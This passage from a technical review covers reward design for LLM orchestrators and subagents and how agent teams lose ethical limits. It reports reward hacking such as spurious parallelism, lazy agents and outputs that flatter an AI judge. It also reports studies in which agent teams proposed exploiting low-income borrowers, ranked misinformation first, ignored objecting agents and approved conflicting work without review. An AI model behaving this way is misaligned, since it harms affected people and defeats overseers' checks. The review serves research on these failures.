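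Each of the ten workers, for example, could add 1 to the output at a cost of 0.5. Each has a reason to withhold that effort unless a fall of 1 in the output reduces their share by at least 0.5. The ten shares would therefore have to fall by at least 5 in total when the output falls by only 1.

A manager can avoid this problem by paying each worker 1 if the output reaches 10 and otherwise keeping whatever they produce. If the others work, a worker that slacks then loses 1 to save 0.5. However, everyone idling is also an equilibrium, because one worker cannot reach the target alone. Bad luck that lowers the output slightly would cost all ten their pay. The manager would also gain from a near miss, since it would keep 9 units instead of handing over 10.

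The theorem matters only when payments have to come out of the team's output. If the reward is just a number used in training, a designer can give every worker credit for the full output. The Coin Game experiments also avoided the limit, because the manager's payments were added to what the players earned. The limit does apply to a manager who pays other companies' workers from a fixed budget.

### Tasks that are not equally easy to measure

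A second limit applies even to a single worker. Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) that paying for a task the manager can measure may lead the worker to neglect one the manager cannot measure.

Suppose a programmer divides its effort between passing tests and keeping the code readable, and the manager can measure only the tests. How burdensome the programmer finds the work depends only on its total effort, and it is willing to do some work without a bonus. If the manager pays a bonus for passing tests, the programmer can earn more by moving effort from readability to tests, without working any harder. It therefore puts all its effort into tests, however small the bonus is. If unreadable code is worthless to the manager, the best bonus is zero. The programmer then has no reason to favour either task and can divide its effort as the manager asks.

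Let t₁ be the effort spent on tests and t₂ the effort spent on readability. Suppose the work is worth t₁ × t₂ to the manager and costs the programmer (t₁ + t₂ − 4)²/2. With no bonus, the programmer puts in 4 units of effort, which are worth 4 to the manager if split evenly. A bonus of 1 per unit of effort on tests raises total effort to 5, but the programmer spends all of it on tests, so the work is worth nothing to the manager.

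Holmström and Milgrom's full model also covers tasks that the manager can measure only with a lot of noise. The manager has to pay a worker that dislikes risk extra to accept a bonus that depends partly on luck, so noisy tasks get weaker bonuses. The bonus for an easily measured task then has to be weaker too, or it will draw effort away from the noisy one. This part of the argument does not apply directly to most learned workers, which maximise average return and are indifferent to risk. The argument about unmeasured tasks does not depend on risk, so it still applies.

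The zero-bonus solution also requires a worker that is willing to do some tasks without a reward. A worker trained only on its reward has no reason to do them, but a language model may follow an instruction because of its earlier training. Holmström and Milgrom also suggest giving the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different workers. For example, one subagent could earn a bonus for finding bugs while another writes the documentation without one. This does not help when code must be readable and also pass its tests, because whoever writes the code is responsible for both.

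## Training language-model orchestrators and their subagents

In the hierarchies described so far, designers usually fixed the number of workers and the form of the directives in advance. A language-model orchestrator writes its directives as text and can create subagents while it works, so it must also learn whether a job needs any. According to Moonshot AI's launch announcement, its K2.5 model can use up to 100 subagents, none of them predefined, and up to 1,500 tool calls, such as web searches.

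*WideSeek-R1* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical cycle. The orchestrator has only one tool, which creates subagents. It writes a brief for each, and the subagents search the web in parallel, each working only from its own brief and what it has found. The orchestrator waits for all of them to finish, reads their findings, and either creates another batch or gives its answer.

Some of the earlier coupling terms do not carry over directly to language-model agents. CHER, for example, uses an estimate of how a small change in the directive would change the worker's return, but a brief is made of discrete words and can't change by arbitrarily small amounts. Most methods instead score the finished job and divide the credit among the agents.

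Designers usually train orchestrators and their subagents with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The system attempts the same task several times, and the advantage of each attempt is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, and success earns 1 and failure 0, each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training then makes the text of successful attempts more likely and that of failures less likely. GRPO does not require a critic, but it was designed for attempts by a single agent. When each attempt involves several agents, designers have to choose what to compare with what.

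### The Kimi K2.5 reward

Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), gives the reward for its orchestrator as

r = (task outcome) + λ₁ × (parallelism) + λ₂ × (subagent completion).

The task outcome measures whether the final answer is right and how good it is. The parallelism score rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents, and the completion score is the proportion of assigned subtasks that the subagents finish.

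The parallelism term addresses what Moonshot calls serial collapse, in which the orchestrator does all the work itself. This can happen because delegation works badly at first. Yuan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Small Model as Master Orchestrator*, saw a similar collapse when they trained an orchestrator by reinforcement learning without first showing it examples. Most of its early tool calls failed, and it drifted towards answering immediately without tools.

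A reward for creating subagents leads to another problem, which Moonshot calls spurious parallelism. The orchestrator can raise its score by creating many subagents without dividing the work usefully. The completion term is meant to prevent this, since subagents given meaningless tasks should complete fewer of them.

To illustrate how much the two terms accomplish, suppose the orchestrator has four strategies, the parallelism score is a tenth of the number of subagents, and the completion score is zero if the orchestrator creates no subagents.

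| Strategy | Task outcome | Parallelism | Completion | Total, λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 0 | Total, both at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work alone | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 3 subagents, useful division | 0.50 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 1.10 |
| 10 subagents, vague briefs | 0.40 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 10 subagents, trivial tasks | 0.55 | 1 | 1 | 1.05 | 1.55 |

The parallelism term gives the useful division a higher score than working alone, but it gives vague briefs a higher score still. The completion term raises the useful division above the vague briefs. Trivial tasks still score highest, because subagents always finish them. CHER's added term has the same weakness, since it also favours directives that workers can easily satisfy.

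Moonshot therefore reduces both weights to zero during training, so that only the task outcome counts by the end. In the example, trivial delegation is then worth 0.55 and working alone 0.60. If practice has raised the success rate of the useful division from 0.50 to 0.75, that division is now worth more than either, and training should favour it. But if the bonuses led the orchestrator to practise mostly trivial delegation, it may go back to working alone. The schedule for withdrawing the bonuses could therefore strongly affect which strategy the orchestrator learns.

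Moonshot's account of the system omits that schedule, the starting weights and the exact formula for the parallelism score. It also includes no comparison of training with and without each term, so outsiders cannot tell how much either contributed.

### Critical steps and frozen subagents

Moonshot also limits the time an attempt can take, measured in critical steps. It divides an attempt into stages, and in each stage the orchestrator either uses a tool or launches a group of subagents. The number of critical steps is the sum, over all stages, of

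(the orchestrator's steps) + (the steps of the slowest subagent).

Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to launch three subagents, which need 10, 10 and 40 steps. The stage takes 41 critical steps. If the orchestrator divides the same work evenly, each subagent needs 20 steps and the stage takes 21. Adding seven useless subagents that finish within 20 steps would leave the total at 21 critical steps. The orchestrator gains nothing by creating them, but the measure does not count the computing power they waste.

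The training tasks also encourage delegation, though the prompts never include an instruction to work in parallel. Many tasks require the orchestrator to search a large number of independent sources or follow several lines of reasoning, and are hard to finish one step at a time within the limits.

Moonshot trained only the orchestrator. The subagents were frozen copies of the model saved at intermediate points in its training, and the learning algorithm treated their output as part of the environment. Moonshot gives two reasons for freezing them. First, the final answer does not show which subagents to reward, since it can be correct even if some did their jobs badly and wrong even if some did them well. Second, training both levels together can be unstable. To save computing power, Moonshot began with small subagents and switched to larger ones later.

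As in the HIRO experiments, freezing the lower level removes most of the non-stationarity but also stops that level from improving, so the subagents cannot learn to follow the orchestrator's briefs better. *Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning* (2026) describes a medical system whose main version freezes the subagents, although the researchers also tested training both levels.

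### What the Kimi results show

On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, K2.5 scored 60.6% as a single agent and 78.4% with subagents. On WideSearch, which requires large tables of facts, the score rose from 72.7% to 79.0%, and the system reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster. On Moonshot's own benchmark, whose tasks are designed to favour parallel work, the score rose from 41.6% to 58.3%.

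In the same report, a single K2.5 agent with a method for managing its limited context window scored 74.9% on BrowseComp, only 3.5 points below the version with subagents. Much of the gain from subagents may therefore come from keeping each agent's context short, which they do as a side effect, and less from dividing the work well.

These comparisons also don't isolate the effect of training the orchestrator, because they lack a version with subagents and an untrained orchestrator. Xu and colleagues tested such a version, using a much smaller model with 4 billion parameters. The table gives its F1 scores on WideSearch for individual entries in the answer tables. F1 combines the share of required entries that the system found with the share of its entries that were correct.

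| | Single agent | Orchestrator and subagents |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.1 | 31.2 |
| After training | 28.1 | 40.0 |

Subagents added 11 points before any training, and training added another 9. The trained system came close to DeepSeek-R1's 41.3 points, which that model scored as a single agent with 671 billion parameters. It was still far from reliable, since only 0.4% of its tables were entirely correct.

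### Other ways to reward parallel work

Besides withdrawing the bonus, designers can stop it from distorting the final policy by keeping it small or giving it only for correct answers. *Parallel-R1* (2025) trains a single model to split its reasoning into parallel branches, and one of its reward schemes uses a small bonus that only correct answers can receive. For 80% of training steps, the reward depends only on accuracy. For the rest, a correct answer receives a reward of 1.2 if the model used parallel branches and 1 if it did not, and a wrong answer receives −1 either way.

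During those steps, a model that is right with probability p when it branches has an expected reward of 2.2p − 1, while one that is right with probability q without branching has an expected reward of 2q − 1. Branching therefore earns more reward whenever p is greater than q/1.1. For a model that is right 60% of the time without branching, this holds even if branching lowers its accuracy to about 55%. The accuracy-only steps counteract this incentive. The bonus is the same for one branched section as for twenty, so it doesn't encourage the model to add more than it needs.

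*ThreadWeaver* (2025) also trains one model to branch, and rewards it for finishing sooner. It reports no clear evidence that the model padded its work with redundant branches, and attributes this to a cap on the bonus, its small weight, a limit of 40,000 tokens per attempt and initial training on well-divided examples. Because these were all used together, it is hard to know which was necessary.

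The system in *ParaAgent* (2026) rewards a model for planning tool calls in a sensible order, but gives positive planning rewards only if the outcome passes a check. Removing that check lowered performance on ToolBench, a test of tool use, more than any other change. Without it, the model could earn rewards for plans that were consistent but left out a tool the task required.

Yuan and colleagues kept all their bonuses in place for the whole of training. Their orchestrator, ParaManager, directs larger language models that stay frozen. Its reward adds four scores, each between 0 and 1:

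- The task score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.
- The format score is the proportion of rounds in which the orchestrator's output has the right structure.
- The diversity score gives half a point for averaging at least 1.25 calls per round and half a point for using at least three different tools.
- The efficiency score averages one score for length and one for tool costs. Each is 1 up to a target and falls steadily to 0 at twice the target.

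The weights look risky because a wrong attempt can score as high as a correct one. A correct attempt that makes one call per round to a single tool scores 3 if it is well formatted and cheap, and so does a wrong attempt that meets both diversity thresholds. But the orchestrator has little reason to create useless subagents, because the thresholds are low and the score stops rising once it meets them. For example, five calls spread over four rounds are enough for the first threshold.

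ParaManager averaged 70.5% over eight benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and coding, compared with 63.4% for a version trained only on examples. Part of that gain came from recovering coding performance lost during training on examples, which had lowered the original model's scores on the two coding benchmarks from about 37% and 40% to 31% and 34%. Reinforcement learning then raised them to 39% and 42%. The gains in mathematics were larger and did not come from recovering lost performance. On AIME 2025, a competition for school students, reinforcement learning raised the score from 66.7% to 84.2%.

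Making calls in parallel also seems to have helped. A version limited to one call at a time averaged 66.5%. In mathematics, the parallel version used about 18% more tokens than the serial one but finished in 529 seconds instead of 660.

### One advantage for every agent

A designer who also trains the subagents must decide how to reward them. Xu and colleagues took the simplest approach, giving every agent in an attempt the same advantage based on whether the final answer was right. They argue that agents are more likely to exploit more elaborate credit schemes.

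A shared advantage has the usual weakness of a team reward, because one subagent's bad work on the table lowers the advantage of all the others.

Attempts with more subagents also produce more text to learn from. If every agent's record counted equally, an attempt with nine subagents, which contains ten records, would have five times as much influence on the update as an attempt with one subagent, which contains two. Xu and colleagues therefore average over the agents in each attempt. They report that this reduces a common failure in which the orchestrator keeps creating subagents without improving the answer.

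### Separate advantages for each level

Hong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Deep Research*, train the orchestrator and its subagents as separate models and reward them differently. Their method is called M-GRPO. The orchestrator's reward is a weighted sum of a score for valid formatting and a score for a correct final answer. A subagent's reward is

β₁ × (valid format) + β₂ × (correct final answer) + β₃ × (a language model's rating of its work).

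At either level, badly formatted output earns nothing.

The rating lets a subagent earn some reward for good work in a failed attempt. If β₂ and β₃ are both 0.5 and we ignore the formatting score, a subagent rated 0.9 in a failed attempt gets 0.45. One rated 0.2 in a successful attempt gets 0.6, so the weaker work still earns more. With weights of 0.2 on the outcome and 0.8 on the rating, the rewards would be 0.72 and 0.36. A larger weight on the rating gives more accurate credit if the judge is good, but it also increases the reward for work that merely impresses the judge.

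M-GRPO compares the orchestrator's reward with its rewards in other attempts at the same question, and each subagent's reward with those of all the subagents that worked on that question. The number of subagent calls varies between attempts, so the system copies subagent records at random or drops some until every attempt has the same number, which was eight in the experiments. An attempt with two calls therefore has as much influence on the subagents' training as one with eight.

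Hong and colleagues tested M-GRPO on GAIA, XBench-DeepSearch and WebWalkerQA, three benchmarks of research and web use. They report that it consistently outperformed both a single agent trained with GRPO and a system with a trained orchestrator and frozen subagents. The second comparison suggests that Moonshot loses some performance by freezing its subagents, although the two companies used different models and tasks.

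One weakness of M-GRPO is that subagents working on the same question may have very different briefs. A subagent looking for an obscure date may score below average however well it searches, while another gets credit for looking up a capital city. *HiMAC* (2026) avoids this by training the two levels on different groups of attempts. To train the planner, the system generates several plans and scores each by the result when the current executor carries it out. To train the executor, it fixes one plan and has the executor attempt it several times, so any differences in reward come from how well the executor did or from chance. This requires extra attempts for the second group.

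### Credit for individual agents

In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Zhang (2026) surveyed 84 selected works and counted 23 that attach rewards or credit to individual agents, eight that attach them to the orchestrator, and only two that attach them to individual messages.

Dr. MAS normalises each agent's rewards using that agent's own average and standard deviation. Suppose that, over two attempts, the orchestrator's rewards are 0 and 1 and a subagent's are 0.8 and 0.9. Normalising all four rewards together, with an average of 0.675, gives both of the subagent's attempts positive advantages, about 0.3 and 0.6, so training encourages its worse attempt as well as its better one. Normalising separately gives the subagent advantages of −1 and 1. But rewards of 0.80 and 0.81 would also become −1 and 1, even if the difference was only noise.

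SHARP uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result. An agent's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the result when it joins the team, averaged over every order in which the agents could join. Suppose subagent A would achieve 4 alone and B would achieve 2, but together they achieve 10. A adds 4 if it joins first and 8 if it joins second, so its value is the average, 6. B adds 2 if it joins first and 6 if it joins second, so its value is 4.

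The two values add up to the team's result of 10. Difference rewards would give A 8 and B 6, because each would get full credit for what they achieve only by working together. Shapley values therefore suit a payment that has to come out of a fixed total. For training, the more important problem is the amount of computation they require. An exact calculation for ten subagents needs the result of all 1,024 possible teams, including the empty one. Running a language model that many times for each task is rarely practical, so large teams need an estimate.

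### Lazy agents

Sharing the final reward equally can also leave one agent doing almost nothing. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found this in ReMA, where a planning agent and a reasoning agent take turns on a mathematics problem. The planner sets intermediate goals and the reasoner is supposed to carry out the calculations. After training, the reasoner often returned a blank or repeated what the planner had written, leaving the planner to do nearly all the work.

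To measure each agent's contribution, Zhang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to one step and recorded how much its predictions for the next step changed. Both agents had substantial influence before training. During training, the reasoner's influence fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, fell from 75.0% to 74.4%. Telling the agents not to give trivial responses raised it to 75.6% but did not restore the reasoner's influence.

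The reasoner's idling differs from ordinary free-riding because it saves no effort. Zhang and colleagues trace it to the training objective, which divides each attempt's total update by its number of turns to stop long conversations from dominating. If one attempt reaches the right answer in two turns and another in six, each turn has a weight of 1/2 in the first attempt and 1/6 in the second. If the turns are otherwise alike, training reinforces a first move that leads to the shorter conversation three times as strongly. Lazy conversations tended to be shorter early in training, so this weighting favored them.

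The division favours short conversations when the answer is right and long ones when it is wrong, because the larger weight it gives short conversations increases both rewards and penalties. Its overall effect therefore depends on how often right and wrong answers occur. Zhang and colleagues write that the objective favours short conversations even among wrong answers because it penalises them less, but their formula implies the opposite.

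The proposed remedy, Dr. MAMR, removes the division and adds two rewards, one of which is for steps that influence what comes next. The wording of a single step can distort the measure of influence, so Dr. MAMR averages it over steps with similar meanings in different attempts. It borrows the idea of averaging from Shapley values but does not calculate what each possible team of agents would achieve.

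The other reward is for restarts. Longer conversations give the reasoner more chances to build on its own mistakes, so it can output a marker to discard its earlier work and start again from the planner's instructions. The reward is 1 if ignoring the earlier work makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely, and −1 if the effect is the reverse.

The table gives average accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks for models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

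| System | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent, trained with GRPO | 55.1 | 58.1 |
| Two agents, untrained | 50.2 | 55.4 |
| Two agents, ReMA | 52.0 | 57.2 |
| Two agents, Dr. MAMR | 58.4 | 62.5 |

Under ReMA, the pair did worse than a single trained agent, and with the smaller model its training reward fell to zero after about 150 steps. Training with Dr. MAMR stayed stable, and the pair beat the single agent by 3 to 4 points. With the larger model, the gain came mostly from the harder tests. The pair did slightly worse than a single agent on MATH500 and on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems. On AIME 2024, its score rose from 16.7% to 26.7%, a difference of only three correct answers out of 30.

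Zhang and colleagues also removed one part of the remedy at a time. On OlympiadBench, the full method with the smaller model scored 52.3%. The score fell to 50.6% without restarts, 47.9% with the division by turns restored, and 45.3% without the influence reward. The division is therefore unlikely to be the whole cause of laziness.

Rewarding influence risks reinforcing confident mistakes, which can change the next step as much as correct calculations do. Only the reward for the final answer distinguishes the two.

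The averaging in WideSeek-R1 has a similar effect on the orchestrator. With one subagent, the orchestrator's text carries half the weight of an attempt, and with nine subagents it carries a tenth. The orchestrator's choices are therefore reinforced more when an attempt succeeds with few subagents, and discouraged less when an attempt fails with many. Xu and colleagues found that performance kept improving as they allowed more subagents, so the effect did not stop their system from using them.

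### Deciding when to stop

Dividing by the number of turns was meant only to balance the updates, but it also affected when the agents stopped. Few methods seem to train this decision deliberately. Among the works selected up to 4 May 2026 for the survey of orchestration traces, Zhang found no reinforcement-learning method that explicitly trained an orchestrator when to stop.

ParaManager, which is in that selection, does choose when to end its work, but it learns this only through its total reward. That reward includes an efficiency score with a target length of 12,288 tokens. Between that length and twice as much, every extra 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by about 0.04. If nothing else in the reward changes, another 1,000-token round is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 4 percentage points. Below the target, extra length doesn't lower the reward,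 so the orchestrator has no reason to stop even when another round would add nothing.

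## How prompted subagents drop parts of a directive

Many systems skip this training. Their orchestrator and subagents are copies of one general-purpose model with different prompts. No reward trains a subagent to follow its brief, so it does so only because the model's earlier training taught it to follow instructions. That training also gave the model standing rules, such as refusing to help with discrimination. A limit can get lost when the orchestrator leaves it out of a brief, or when a subagent objects and nobody acts on the objection.

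The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* argues that a group can lack safety properties that its members have. The most direct test compares a model with a team of its own copies.

### The same model alone and in a team

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents with teams of agents on 12 tasks. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and the main experiments used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

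Ten of the tasks begin with a client's request to a consultancy, modelled on a case in which a US federal agency took action against a company or person. Agents with roles such as research director, cost analyst and web-search intern email one another, and a communication director writes the final proposal. The single agent receives a list of the same roles and must simulate the discussion before writing the proposal.

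In the other two tasks, a project manager on a software team divides the job into tickets for coders, who can communicate with each other only by asking for approval of their work. One task is to recommend 50 news articles that attract as many views as possible while keeping misinformation below 5%. The researchers gave false articles more views on average, so the two goals conflict. The other task is to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, when treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one.

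Shen and colleagues scored the software by running it. They had seven language models from different companies grade the proposals separately on business value and ethics, then averaged the grades. The ethics rubric came from Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave. A low ethics score therefore means that a proposal departs from Anthropic's own rules, and Shen and colleagues do not claim that it measures ethics more broadly.

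In one consultancy task, a bank wants to raise its lending profits by 25%. The bank notes in its request that its most profitable customers, who bring in 3.2 times as much revenue per dollar lent, often include lower-income households and certain minority communities. Much of that revenue comes from late fees and repeated refinancing. Working alone, Opus 4.1 refused to target these customers and proposed financial-health programmes instead. A team of agents proposed finding customers in areas where households earn less than $45,000, selling them loans with 18-month refinancing cycles and keeping records to defend the practice to regulators. Shen and colleagues report that, on scales from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35.

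Across all ten consultancy tasks, teams scored 0.55 higher on business and 0.48 lower on ethics than single agents. Part of the ethics gap arose because single agents refused more often, and a refusal earns close to the top ethics mark. When Shen and colleagues excluded refusals, the gap shrank from 2.92 points to 2.27 on the graders' original scale of 1 to 7, which left about 78% of it.

Human raters also scored proposals from single agents higher than those from teams. Shen and colleagues paid online workers to rate 74 of the proposals without telling them whether a single agent or a team had written each one. The raters had to judge what would happen if a company followed the proposal, and to give no credit for cautious wording. Their ratings averaged 0.72 for single agents and 0.38 for teams, or 0.70 and 0.38 without refusals. The model graders' ratings of the same 74 proposals averaged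 0.85 and 0.42, a somewhat larger gap. Only one person rated each proposal, so the study could not measure agreement between raters.

### Limits that never reach a subagent

In the news task, the written assignment included a limit on misinformation, but the limit did not always reach the coders. In one run, the coder responsible for the evaluation script received no instructions about misinformation and devised a strategy that maximised misinformation. It then asked the coder in charge of ranking, which had written a more balanced algorithm, to approve the strategy. The ranking coder approved it without pointing out the conflict.

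Another example shows how completely a goal can be reversed. A single agent ranked each article by

engagement × (1 − 0.7 × misinformation risk),

while a team's code ranked it by

0.7 × misinformation score + 0.3 × confidence.

The single agent and the team both rank articles from highest score to lowest. Suppose a sensational false article has an engagement score of 0.9 and a misinformation score of 0.9, a dull but accurate one has 0.5 and 0.1, and confidence is 0.8 for both. The single agent's formula gives the false article 0.33 and the accurate one 0.47. The team's formula gives them 0.87 and 0.31, so the team ranks the false article first.

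The single agent's recommendations contained 20% misinformation and attracted 2.7 million views, while the team's contained 88% and attracted 4.1 million. Neither met the assignment's targets of less than 5% misinformation and at least 5 million views. Another agent on the team had written documentation that listed low misinformation as a goal. The team's formula leaves out views, so the fault looks more like a misunderstanding between agents than a decision to trade accuracy for views.

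In the consultancy, the client had usually never stated the missing limit. The model had to supply it from its training, and did so more readily when it considered the whole request. Agents that worked only on financial projections or market research carried on without seeing the concerns others had raised. An agent asked to estimate refinancing revenue has little to object to if it does not know which customers the bank means to target.

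Dayan and Hinton deliberately hid the higher-level task from their workers. This is harmless if each order includes every limit the worker has to respect, but an orchestrator that writes its own briefs may leave one out without detecting the omission.

### Objections that nobody has to answer

Some agents in the consultancy objected. Other agents then ignored the objectors' emails or stopped writing to them, and the work continued among those willing to take part. The agent that assembled the proposal was therefore less likely to refuse.

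Agents also tended to accommodate one another. When one suggested an unethical strategy, others often added warnings or safeguards instead of rejecting it. The bank proposal's plan for defensive record-keeping arose this way, after some agents raised ethical concerns and the team responded by documenting a business justification for the strategy.

How a team handles objections can matter more than how often its members object. Suppose each of five agents would independently refuse a request 60% of the time. The team would stop 8% of the time if all five had to refuse, and 99% of the time if one refusal were enough. Copies of the same model probably don't decide independently, so the real difference would be smaller. Giving every agent a veto would also block many legitimate jobs.

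Shen and colleagues report that simple review-based interventions did not close the gap. They mention these experiments only in their list of contributions and give no results, so it is hard to know what kinds of review failed. In the software transcripts, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve a ticket without checking whether it conflicted with their own work, which may explain why review did not help. A reviewer that sees only the ticket also cannot notice that a limit is missing from it.

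These explanations come from reading transcripts. Shen and colleagues do not report rerunning the same teams with a missing limit restored to the tickets, so the study does not show how much of the gap each mechanism causes.

### Which teams show the gap

The size of the gap depends heavily on the model. The table shows how much working in a team changed the ethics score for Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, and Opus 4.5, released three months later.

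| Setting | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 |
| News recommendation | −0.142 | No significant change in the gap |

With Opus 4.5, the team's business advantage in the consultancy also fell, from 0.55 to 0.06, so the newer teams did not combine the older teams' business results with a single agent's restraint. In the news task, Opus 4.5 recommended less misinformation alone and in a team, but the two setups still differed.

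Shen and colleagues suspect that Opus 4.5 had extra safety training, because Anthropic had tested it specifically on tasks that agents carry out by email. That could explain the consultancy result, but the gap also closed for the sepsis team, which used tickets rather than email. Training can't make a coder respect a numerical limit it has never seen, which may be why the gap in the news task remained.

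Claude Sonnet 4 showed a gap similar to Opus 4.1's, while OpenAI's models did not show one consistently. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics whether it worked alone or in a team. GPT-5-mini did better business work alone because its teams often failed to send emails or format them correctly.

Hierarchy itself does not seem to be the cause. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consultancy teams of 3 to 16 agents with hierarchical, hub-and-spoke, flat or random structures. Hierarchies and hubs scored slightly lower on both business and ethics, but the proportion of agents prompted to ignore ethics mattered much more. In the software tasks, single Opus 4.1 agents scored about 0.95 for ethics and teams of two, four or eight scored between about 0.75 and 0.85, so much of the loss appeared with only two agents.

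All of these scores measure the output of a single job. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026), which also studies teams of individually aligned agents, acknowledges that judging safety by outcomes within a task can miss harm that builds up over time.

### Ordinary failures in older systems

Teams also drop requirements unrelated to ethics. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) analysed about 200 records from seven systems, averaging more than 15,000 lines each. They sorted the failures into 14 types in three groups, a classification called MAST.

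| Group | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Specification issues | 41.8% | Breaking the task's requirements, repeating steps, not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 36.9% | Withholding information, ignoring another agent's input, not asking for clarification |
| Task verification | 21.3% | Stopping too early, checking the result incompletely or wrongly |

When three people first used the categories to label the same five records, their agreement was 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. After they revised the definitions over several rounds, agreement reached 0.88.

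The specification issues category in MAST includes cases where agents broke requirements they had received, so it mixes errors in the directive with deviations by the worker. Single agents also repeat steps and overlook requirements, so each category's share of failures does not measure how many failures come from working in a team.

Six of the systems failed on between 41% and 87% of their tasks, but these rates can't be used to rank them because only two of the six attempted the same set of tasks. The systems ran on GPT-4o and Claude 3, and newer models would probably fail less often. Cemri and colleagues expected that better models alone would not be enough, because they attributed many failures to how designers had organised the teams. Their changes to role descriptions and team structure improved the results of ChatDev, a simulated software company, by 15.6%, but left it far from reliable.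 The Opus 4.5 results suggest that a better model can remove more of the problem than they expected, at least for ethical limits.

### Hiding the orchestrator from its workers

Agents in the consultancy and software teams knew who their colleagues were, but some products hide the orchestrator from the workers. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (Fukui, 2026) compared teams of five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents that had a visible leader, a hidden orchestrator or no leader. A visible leader sent summaries under its own name, while a hidden orchestrator's summaries reached the workers as updates to team policy. Some teams also received long ethical instructions.

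In the first task, an automated facility increasingly pressured the agents to punish one another and finally to expel a member into freezing weather. Fukui measured "dissociation" with an index that rises when agents put more of their output into a private monologue or use more protective language, and falls when they use more sexual language. Among teams with the long instructions, the index averaged 0.65 with a hidden orchestrator and −0.34 with a visible leader, a difference of about one standard deviation. Teams with a visible leader did not differ significantly from teams without one.

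The index is unlikely to measure anything like dissociation. It counts protective language as a sign of dissociation, although Fukui elsewhere treats a lack of such language as harmful. The hidden orchestrator's prompt also stated that members could not directly see what it said, which was an obvious reason for it to say less in public. Of its actions, 44% were private, compared with 22% for visible leaders. The workers did not have this prompt, but their share of private actions was also higher under a hidden orchestrator, at 11% compared with 5%, so the prompt probably does not explain the whole effect.

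Fukui registered the hypotheses after collecting all the data for the first task but before analysing any data. The registered hypotheses did not include the comparison between orchestrators and their own workers.

The second task was to review a software specification with three planted errors. All 125 teams found at least one, and at most two teams missed any given error, so how a team was arranged had no detectable effect on its work. But the scoring was crude because it relied on keywords and recorded hits even in all 60 specifications without planted errors. In three small pilots with an older model, Llama 3.3 70B, the share of teams that found any error fell from 89% to 62% to 11%, so the result for Sonnet may not apply to weaker models. Fukui did not measure whether workers carried out what the leader or orchestrator wanted, so the study leaves open whether hiding an orchestrator makes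 workers more likely to drop a directive.

### Tracing a failure to one level

The agent that makes the visible mistake is not always the one that caused it. If a ticket omits the limit on misinformation, the coder's program breaks the limit, but the project manager made the error. An engineer can test this by correcting the brief and running the same worker again, then restoring the original brief and trying a different worker. Suppose each combination runs 20 times, with these numbers of successes:

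| | Original worker | Replacement worker |
|---|---|---|
| Original brief | 4 | 5 |
| Corrected brief | 16 | 17 |

Correcting the brief adds 12 successes and replacing the worker adds one, so the brief is the main cause. If the replacement had succeeded 15 times with the original brief, perhaps because it was more capable and inferred the missing limit, either change alone would have been nearly enough. The engineer could then choose the easier one.

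Each combination needs many runs because a language model can respond differently to the same prompt. Twenty runs are enough to detect a difference as large as the one in the table, but detecting a rise from 45% to 55% would take nearly 400 runs of each version by the usual statistical standards.

Because this is expensive, researchers have asked language models to read the record of a failed run and find the fault. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Under this definition, if a project manager omits a limit and a coder then breaks it, the project manager is the one responsible, provided that restoring the limit would have saved the run. On labelled failures from 127 systems, the best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and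 14.2% for finding the exact step.

*AgenTracer* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model for this job. Its training examples were made by correcting steps in failed runs and replaying them, and by planting faults in successful runs. The paper reports that the model outperformed much larger commercial models by up to 18% on the same benchmark. Replaying a run still provides better evidence when practical, because it tests whether a change would have helped.

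### Putting more into the brief

*How we built our multi-agent research system*, a June 2025 post by Anthropic's engineers, describes how they improved the briefs in a research system. At first, the orchestrator sent short instructions, such as to research the semiconductor shortage. One subagent investigated the 2021 car chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains.

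The engineers then had the orchestrator give every subagent an objective, an answer format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. They also added rules for how much effort to spend on a question. A simple fact needs one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, a comparison might need two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research can use more than ten subagents. The post is a practical account and does not test each change separately.

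Such briefs should reduce duplicated work, but one could contain all four parts and still omit the limit on misinformation. A simple precaution is to copy the user's limits word for word into every brief, including the reviewers'. For ten subagents and 100 words of limits, this adds only 1,000 words. Reviewers can then check the work against the limits, though they may still fail to do so. Copying also doesn't help with limits the user never stated, like those in the consultancy.

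### Who has authority over a subagent

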